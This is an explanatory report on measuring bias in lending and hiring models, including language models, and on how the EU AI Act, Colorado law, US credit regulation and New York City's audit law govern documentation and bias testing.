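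After training, the bank can change the decision rule. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, it could relax the cut-off for group B and approve 40 more people. If half of them repaid, the bank would have made 20 more good loans and 20 more bad ones, and precision in group B would fall from 90% to 87.5%. It could also reach 0.8 by approving 50 fewer people from group A, which would help nobody. Separate cut-offs are the easiest method to apply, but they are also the hardest to defend in court because two applicants with the same score get different decisions based on their group. Relaxing the cut-off for everyone avoids that objection but also means approving more people from group A.

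### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A search among equally accurate models can reduce a gap without using race in training. This kind of search also fits US disparate impact cases, which have three steps. First, the person suing shows that a practice has worse results for a protected group. The firm may then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. The person can still win by pointing to an alternative that meets the need equally well with less disparity.

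Training usually involves random choices, such as which records the software samples and in what order. Retraining can therefore produce models that are equally accurate but approve different people, and some will have smaller gaps between groups than others. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases and that firms should make reasonable efforts to find them.

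Laufer and colleagues proved that accuracy and equal selection rates necessarily conflict only above a certain level of accuracy. In the bank's example, a lender who knew in advance who would repay could equalise the approval rates at 60% by refusing 200 good borrowers from group A, making 200 mistakes among 2,000 applicants. The bank's actual model makes 280, because it refuses 140 people who would repay and approves 140 who would not. Equal rates are therefore mathematically possible at the bank's present accuracy. But the bank can't know in advance who will repay, so it may not be able to find such a model. Laufer and colleagues caution that many of the combinations they prove possible may not be achievable by any reasonable model.

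Their experiments suggest modest gains. They trained 10,000 models of each type on two public datasets and simulated a firm that trains up to 100 and keeps the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. On US income data, the search reduced this gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also became slightly more useful to the firm, while logistic regression, a simpler method, became less useful. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no reliable difference.

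The model with the smallest gap in the firm's tests often did not have the smallest gap on new data. With random forests, the search picked the model that was best on new data, out of 100, less than 40% of the time. An honest firm will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so not every rejected model is evidence of bad faith. The same chance variation could also let a dishonest firm report a gap that is small only on its test data.

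Firms searching for a less discriminatory model also want to know when they may stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a stopping rule that estimates, after each new model, how much training another is likely to help at most. A firm could show a court this estimate as evidence that it had searched long enough. On the paper's credit and housing data, each further model after about 60 narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and sometimes ten models were enough. The rule covers only repeated retraining, so a firm might still do better with different inputs or a different type of model.

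How much accuracy a firm should give up is less clear. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists thresholds that recur in practice. A firm may accept an alternative that comes within one or two percentage points of the original, performs within the original's margin of error, or still beats the firm's previous system. Under the last threshold, the imaginary bank could accept any model that performs better than its old points score.

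Some firms are much stricter. One interviewee told Black and colleagues about modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another found this hard to reconcile with firms' usual practice of letting a model lose a few per cent of its performance before retraining it. At many firms the fair lending team can only advise, and executives decide whether a fairer model is worth its cost. The interviewees said they did this work mainly because regulators examined it, and US federal agencies have since retreated from disparate impact. The sample left out small lenders and state regulators, and interviewees may have described their own compliance work favourably, so practice elsewhere could well be worse.

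### Testing without data on race or health

Calculating a group's selection rate requires knowing who belongs to the group. A company that sells credit models may never see an applicant, and the lenders that use its models know incomes and debts but seldom race, religion or disability. In the European Union, data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, although the AI Act permits this use for correcting bias under strict conditions. Applicants may also have good reasons not to tell a bank about an illness.

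US mortgage applicants may state their race, but lenders outside the mortgage market generally don't have this information and estimate it from surnames and addresses, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Regulators have accepted these estimates, and Black and colleagues think this has given lenders a reason not to ask customers directly. Lenders have no established way to estimate most other characteristics, such as disability or national origin. An engineer said that bias testing of credit models mostly covered race and sex.

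Estimates can also understate a gap. Suppose the method puts 20% of the bank's applicants in the wrong group, regardless of whether the model approved them. The measured selection rate would be 76% for group A and 64% for group B. The impact ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.75, and the bank would pass the four-fifths test because of measurement error.

### How to test a language model

Developers of language models test for bias with question sets such as BBQ, whose results Anthropic reports in its system cards, and with paired applications like those in the mortgage experiments by Bowen and colleagues. The researcher chooses the name or other sign of identity on each application, so the test doesn't need the missing data. Economists have long used this method to test human employers. Paired tests measure unequal treatment of equal applicants, so they can miss disparate impact, such as the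 effect on recent immigrants when a system awards points for years at the current address.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for white-sounding names, a slightly larger gap than a field experiment had found among large American employers. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Most later models also favoured women. Newer training could plausibly have reversed the bias, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023.

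Changing the question can reverse the apparent direction of the bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with the same career and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by about 1% to 3%. The versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues tested names and wording separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect.

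The largest gap comes from lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) reports an audit that tested four small open-weight models on real mortgage applications, using neighbourhood to signal race. Three of the models denied applications from minority neighbourhoods more often than financially identical ones from white neighbourhoods, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The audit also compared the standard codes that the models gave as reasons for denial. According to the paper, there can be disparities in these codes even when approval rates look fine.

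*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Only the hiring tests were sensitive enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one from an earlier study. The improvement in a candidate's rank from being listed first was about as large as any difference between demographic groups.

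Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models usually recognise a standard paired test. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models mostly said it was a test of fairness or bias. However, the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just reflect that the applications were the same. To avoid these problems, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applicants of different quality and rotated the names among them. Almost no model then identified the request as a bias test unprompted.

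When a language model summarises applications for a human reader, developers have to test the summaries as well as the decisions. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries in *Bias in the Tails*. The facts stayed largely the same when the applicant's name changed, but the evaluative language varied, mostly in the strongest praise and criticism. In their simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions unstable in both directions, which a comparison of group averages can miss.

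### How the test settings change the result

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how much a test's wording affects models' answers. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, wording the question in five equivalent ways. In 17.1% of cases the answer changed at least once. Some of this variation was chance. When the comparison used three attempts each, 10.5% of answers changed across different wordings and 6.3% changed across identical ones.

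The type of task also mattered. When Gan and colleagues used the same statements in four kinds of test, the order of two models reversed in 9 of 28 pairings. A claim that one model is less biased than another may therefore hold only for the test that produced it. The easiest remedy they offer is to vary the prompts. When they spread 200 questions over many prompts instead of using one, the average error, measured against the result for their full set of prompts, fell from 10.6 to 1.9 points.

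Sampling settings can hide a bias. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in judicial decisions, reports that models were less consistent at higher temperatures but showed fewer statistically significant biases. The paper suggests that the randomness may mask biases that are still there. A developer could therefore improve its test results by raising the temperature, even though this makes the model less consistent.

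A tester who discards refusals as missing data will miss any bias in them. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that models refuse to write harmful content about some groups more readily than about others, with differences by gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion. In lending, a model that declines to assess some applicants has in effect turned them down, so the bank should count those cases.

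Mitigations also need testing under realistic conditions. Bowen and colleagues reduced the racial gap in mortgage recommendations with simple changes to the instructions. But Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions failed once the prompts contained realistic hiring context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks recommend changing the model's internal representations instead of relying on prompts alone. That requires access to the model's parameters, which a bank renting a closed model doesn't have.

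### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should disclose these choices whenever they publish a claim about fairness. To show why, they tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted how often its answers contained stereotyped words and recorded the rate for the worst-affected group. The rate was 23% when the model continued a story and 4% when it wrote a human resources memo, so with a 5% threshold it would fail on the stories and pass on the memos. When they reran the same prompts with different random seeds, the rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

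Their Fairness Card would accompany a model card. It has eight required fields:

- the exact model and the system around it
- the intended use
- the harms under study
- the groups and combinations of groups
- the test procedure
- the measures and pass marks
- any mitigation and its costs
- the plan for monitoring after release

The test procedure needs the most detail because it covers the prompts and their variants, the sampling settings, the number of runs and the treatment of refusals. For the bank's language model, an entry detailed enough for another bank to repeat the test might read: "1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the name; ten wordings of the instruction; temperature 0.7; five runs of each; refusals counted as denials."

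One objection is that companies will treat the card as a formality, or choose the prompts on which their model does best. Vladimirova and colleagues concede that developers can game the card, but reply that it standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open, so critics can at least see what a developer chose. The card does not directly address how decisions about jobs or credit affect different groups, so a lender would still need to report selection rates for its real applicants. If a supplier changes its model or safety filters without notice, the card may describe a system that customers no longer use.

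## What must be documented and tested by law?

Model cards and Fairness Cards are voluntary, but some laws now require much of the same information. The most demanding is the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document certain systems and examine them for bias before selling or using them. In the United States, the requirements vary by state and industry. In 2026, Colorado repealed a law that would have required companies to guard against discrimination by their AI systems, and the federal regulator of consumer credit removed a rule that had given lenders a reason to test for bias.

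### Which systems the AI Act covers

Most of the Act's documentation and testing duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, hiring, education, public benefits and policing. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices.

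The duties fall mainly on the provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system and either sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that a company that builds a system for its own use also counts as a provider. The imaginary bank built its loan model itself, so it is both provider and deployer.

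These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they did this because the technical standards that show companies how to comply were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act.

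A provider that lawfully sold or started using a system before the deadline can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The bank has used version 2.1 of its loan model since March 2026, so it could avoid the Act's paperwork by leaving that version alone. It probably couldn't do this for long, because it will eventually have to retrain the model, and companies and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining on newer loans is a significant change.

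The Act leaves out several uses where a mistake could kill someone. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Aircraft come under separate aviation law, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the detailed rules. The Omnibus similarly moved machinery to its own product law.

### What Article 10 requires on data and bias

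Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The provider must keep track of where the data came from, why they were originally collected, how it labelled and cleaned them, and what it assumes they measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must also suit the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system.

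The bank would have trouble with representativeness because its training data contain no refused applicants and very few recent immigrants. Article 10 requires the bank to identify such gaps and work out how to address them. The bank could, for instance, collect more data on recent immigrants or stop using the model for them.

The provider must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The Act particularly emphasises systems whose outputs affect their future inputs, as in lending, where a bank gets no repayment records for the people it refuses.

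Article 10 does not specify a measure of fairness or a maximum gap between groups. A bank could report that precision is the same in both groups and leave out a gap in approval rates. Article 9, on risk management, limits this freedom a little by requiring providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A provider therefore shouldn't calculate several fairness measures and then pick the most flattering one, though it still makes the initial choice. The delayed technical standards may eventually narrow that choice.

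### Using sensitive data to find bias

The EU's special restrictions on data about ethnicity, religion and health do not cover sex or age, so a bank can test for differences between women and men without needing an exemption.

The Omnibus added Article 4a, which replaces an earlier exemption in Article 10. The provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if it meets six conditions:

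- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
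- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test, under which processing only had to be necessary. The EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026 and recommended keeping strict necessity, according to the National Law Review (2026). Lawmakers restored the stricter wording in the final text, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Articles that describe the Commission's proposal are therefore out of date on this point.

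The lawmakers widened the exemption to cover deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council give the example of software that scores applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of a public service. For this wider group, Article 4a permits testing but states that it creates no obligation to test.

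Two of the conditions could hinder good testing. If no other party may receive the data, a company that sells credit models can't ask its client banks for their customers' ethnicity. The wider exemption partly solves this, because each bank can now run the test itself. The deletion rule is harder to work around, since a bank that corrects a bias in version 2.1 and deletes the data may have to collect them again to test version 2.2. But a permanent file of customers' ethnicity and illnesses would be dangerous if someone stole or misused it.

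### The technical file and the instructions for use

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it sells or uses the system, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must contain enough for the authorities to judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the system's purpose and versions
- its design choices and assumptions
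- the origin and preparation of the data
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the test methods and results, with dated and signed reports
- the changes made over the system's lifetime
- the plan for monitoring it in use

The results must include measures of potentially discriminatory impacts. The bank's model card already has a row for most of this, but one line on each topic would not be enough. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger firms.

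Few people outside the company will read the documentation. For almost all the uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, and an outside body is involved only for some biometric systems, such as face recognition. The authorities can demand the documentation, but Article 11 gives rejected applicants and journalists no right to it. A provider that considers its system too harmless to count as high-risk, even though its use is listed in Annex III, must also document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

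Deployers receive the shorter instructions for use under Article 13, which must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the known risks, the oversight measures and any maintenance the system needs. If the bank sold its loan model to another lender, it would have to warn the buyer that the model underestimates risk just below the cut-off.

The requirements that matter most for bias and explanation are qualified. The provider must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and describe the system's technical ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". A provider of credit models could hardly argue that results by group are irrelevant, but the provider of a less obviously sensitive system might. Article 13 also requires in general terms that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately,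 but it does not specify how much a deployer must understand about a model that even its developer cannot fully explain.

### General-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose language model has separate duties under Article 53, which took effect in August 2025. It must write technical documentation that the authorities can ask to see, give different information to companies that build the model into their own products, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

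The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the first two duties. It has entries for the model's architecture and size, intended uses, licence, training process, data sources, and the computing power and energy used. Each entry is labelled as being for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The European Parliament and Council confirm that developers can rely on a code that has passed the official assessment, but signing the Code of Practice does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies.

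Article 53 is weak on bias. The developer must document the methods used to detect identifiable biases in the data, where applicable, but does not have to test how the model treats job or loan applicants. The company that turns the model into a high-risk system has to do that testing. If a bank builds a lending tool on a language model, it becomes the tool's provider and must meet Article 10 using what the developer tells it about the training data. Anthropic's system card, for example, describes the sources only in general terms.

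### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that resembled the European approach. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess the impact of each system. Developers had to give deployers summaries of the training data and descriptions of known discrimination risks. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, developers would also have had to publish an inventory of uses and report newly discovered discrimination risks to the state's attorney general and to deployers within 90 days.

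None of these requirements took effect. The start date had moved to 30 June 2026, and the AI company xAI challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. xAI's lawsuit was still pending at the time, and *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that the case could delay the new law too.

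The new law applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services. The technology does not have to use machine learning, so a simple points score can qualify. Developers who sell such a system must give each deployer:

- a general statement of its intended uses and known harmful uses
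- the categories of training data, as far as they know them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices

They also have to report important updates and keep records for three years.

A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. The person can ask which kinds of personal data the system used, correct wrong data and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the system.

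Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) notes that businesses had criticised the earlier risk-management and assessment duties as too broad. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that many people in the technology industry feared the cost would lead companies to avoid Colorado, and the new text followed several years of negotiation with groups that wanted stronger consumer protection. A defender of the new law can add that discrimination remains illegal. Developers and deployers can both be liable under existing state law, in proportion to their fault, and a contract clause that shifts a company's own liability to the other side is void.

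The main objection is that individual notices don't reveal disparate impact, and the new law doesn't require anyone to compare results between groups. It may even discourage testing, because developers have to disclose only known limitations and risks. A company that finds a gap arguably has to tell its customers, which it could avoid by never testing. The 2024 law would have made this harder, because its duty of care also covered reasonably foreseeable risks.

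The new law has other gaps. A bank that builds a model only for its own use does not count as a developer, so it has a deployer's duties but not the documentation duties it would have under the AI Act. Tools that only summarise information for a human reader are also exempt, provided they do not produce a score, a recommendation or another influential inference, even though Nghiem and colleagues found that summaries can be biased too.

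Enforcement will probably be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before the state takes action, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first financial year, the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the extra work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general also has to adopt detailed rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, so companies could have little time to adapt.

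### US credit regulation and the incentive to test

US lenders have had a reason to test for bias even though no law specifically requires it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Since the 1970s, the act's implementing regulation had referred to an "effects test", under which lenders could be liable for disparate impact. A lender that ignored a large gap between groups risked an investigation or a lawsuit.

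The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact if their text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits their purpose. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination. It adds that the original regulation relied only on congressional committee reports, which cannot replace the text. The CFPB also worries that, to avoid liability, lenders might consider race when designing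 their policies, and that uncertainty about the effects on different groups might deter them from innovating.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. Opponents replied that the Supreme Court itself had used "on the basis of" when describing disparate impact. They also pointed out that the Act requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when awarding punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation were intentional. One federal appeals court has held that the Act covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

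Several opponents of the rule argued that disparate impact is especially important for AI credit models, because intent is hard to prove. This seems right, since a model that combines hundreds of inputs can produce a gap that nobody at the bank intended or noticed, and a ban on intentional discrimination may not apply. Supporters answered that the ban still covers a lender that deliberately uses a stand-in for race, and that a neutral policy can be evidence of intent if the lender adopted it for a discriminatory reason.

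The effect on testing will probably differ by type of loan. Disparate impact claims remain possible under the federal Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws. One anonymous commenter expected banks to keep their compliance programmes largely unchanged, because states and private plaintiffs can still bring claims. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, such as those the imaginary bank offers, a lender in a state without such a law faces much less risk of federal action. Some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may still use estimates of their customers' race to check their own compliance.

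Lenders may also see less reason to search for less discriminatory models, since those searches helped protect them in disparate impact cases. Consumer advocates expect weaker enforcement, as the National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). But a cautious lender might keep testing, because a future government could restore the effects test while today's loans are still outstanding.

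### California and federal purchasing

California's main AI transparency laws concern what developers publish. SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions before releasing it. The largest companies must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties, and summarise their assessments of those risks. A system card can contain the required report, so companies that already publish them may not need a new kind of document. SB 53 does not require testing for bias in lending or hiring.

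A second California law, AB 2013, covers generative AI far more widely, including systems from small companies. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training datasets that states the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, when the data were collected, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. A bank could learn from this summary whether a supplier licensed its data, but the law does not require developers to report how well the data represent women, immigrants or older people.

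The US government also asks for documentation as a customer. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies buying language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report problems. These requirements are meant to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, so a supplier could satisfy them without comparing results for different groups of job or loan applicants. New York City's law on hiring tools is a rare American example of a law that requires a bias audit.

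| Rule | Who must document | Who must test for bias | Who sees the result | From when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act: uses in Annex III, such as credit and hiring | Provider | Provider | Authorities on request; deployers get the instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: products such as medical devices | Provider | Provider | Authorities and outside assessors; deployers get the instructions for use | 2 August 2028 |
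| AI Act: general-purpose models | Model developer | No test of decisions required; developer describes its methods for finding bias in data | Authorities and companies building on the model; the public sees a summary of training content | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer; deployer keeps records | Nobody | Deployers get the documentation; people affected get notices | 1 January 2027 |
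| US Regulation B, as amended | No AI-specific duty | Nobody; the effects test had encouraged it | No required disclosure of bias tests | 21 July 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Nobody | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Nobody | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| US federal purchasing guidance | Suppliers of language models | No test of decisions about people | The agency buying the model | Issued December 2025 |

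## How much do developers disclose in practice?

Many of these laws are new or not yet in force, so developers still largely decide how much to publish. Researchers have scored the best-known developers on transparency three times since 2023, and the average score fell sharply in 2025. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of their hiring tools since 2023, but few have done so, and the audits reveal little about discrimination.

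### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. The indicators measure whether companies disclose specific details, such as their five largest sources of licensed data and the energy consumed by the final training run.

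The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for another six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public information. They used an AI agent to help with the search and checked everything it found by hand.

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a very good one.

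Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and made several existing ones stricter. It also added four companies that all scored badly. These were xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek (which scored 32) and Alibaba (26), according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the index. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

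Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by some of the index's authors, reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released the model card for Gemini 2.5 late. Meta's index score fell from 60 to 31. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

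The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how customers use their models and the effects on society. Ten of the 13 published none of the key information on energy, emissions or water. Most companies reported tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions can score well without being good at the task.

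Releasing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Among developers that release them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30.

The imaginary bank couldn't learn from a high score whether a model treats loan applicants equally, because none of the indicators is specifically about bias. The scores are also becoming dated, because developers have replaced many of the models covered in the December 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest.

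### Model cards on Hugging Face

Many developers who share models on Hugging Face are far too small for the index. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards from the site and recorded whether each covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. They were following Liang and colleagues, who analysed 32,000 cards in 2024. Mamirov and colleagues say that earlier work showed the site is representative of how developers document their models.

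More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially, and about 20% mentioned interpretability. The gaps on bias are harder to excuse than those on interpretability, because developers can test any model for bias.

The cards are also hard to compare. They used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A bank choosing among ten models would have to read each card in full to check whether anything was missing.

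Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models from large and small developers, and xAI got about 80%, compared with its 14 in the Stanford index. The two scores measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks, so a company could do well by publishing a thorough safety document while disclosing little about energy use or customers. The index covered Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), while Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed documentation for the newer Grok 4.1. A company that advertises a transparency score should therefore say who produced it and which model it covers.

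### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

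The auditor calculates impact ratios that compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require a test for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

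Using the median can hide a large gap, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer invites only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for invitations is 0.43.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures might differ for warehouses or restaurants.

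The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use the same software, one may therefore need an audit and the other not, depending on how much weight each gives its score. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, employers that keep human managers in the predominant role can properly regard themselves as exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

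An outsider who finds no audit from an employer can't tell whether the employer has no tool to audit, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

Some employers probably withheld their audits. In a companion study, auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Yet only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began.

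### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, all that the researchers could find up to early November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is easier to reconcile with the earlier result than it seems, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any of them is below 0.8.

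The ratios are often unreliable because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 100 applicants have not stated their sex, the published ratio is 0.8. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected every one, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 200, and the ratio would be 0.4. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.4.

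Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the audits that reported how many applicants were missing and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law lets auditors use invented test data if there are too few real applicants, and one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. A company can then post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if the company sets a much stricter cut-off than the other employers.

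### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and until recently mostly waited for complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise. The department had received few complaints and preferred an "education-first approach".

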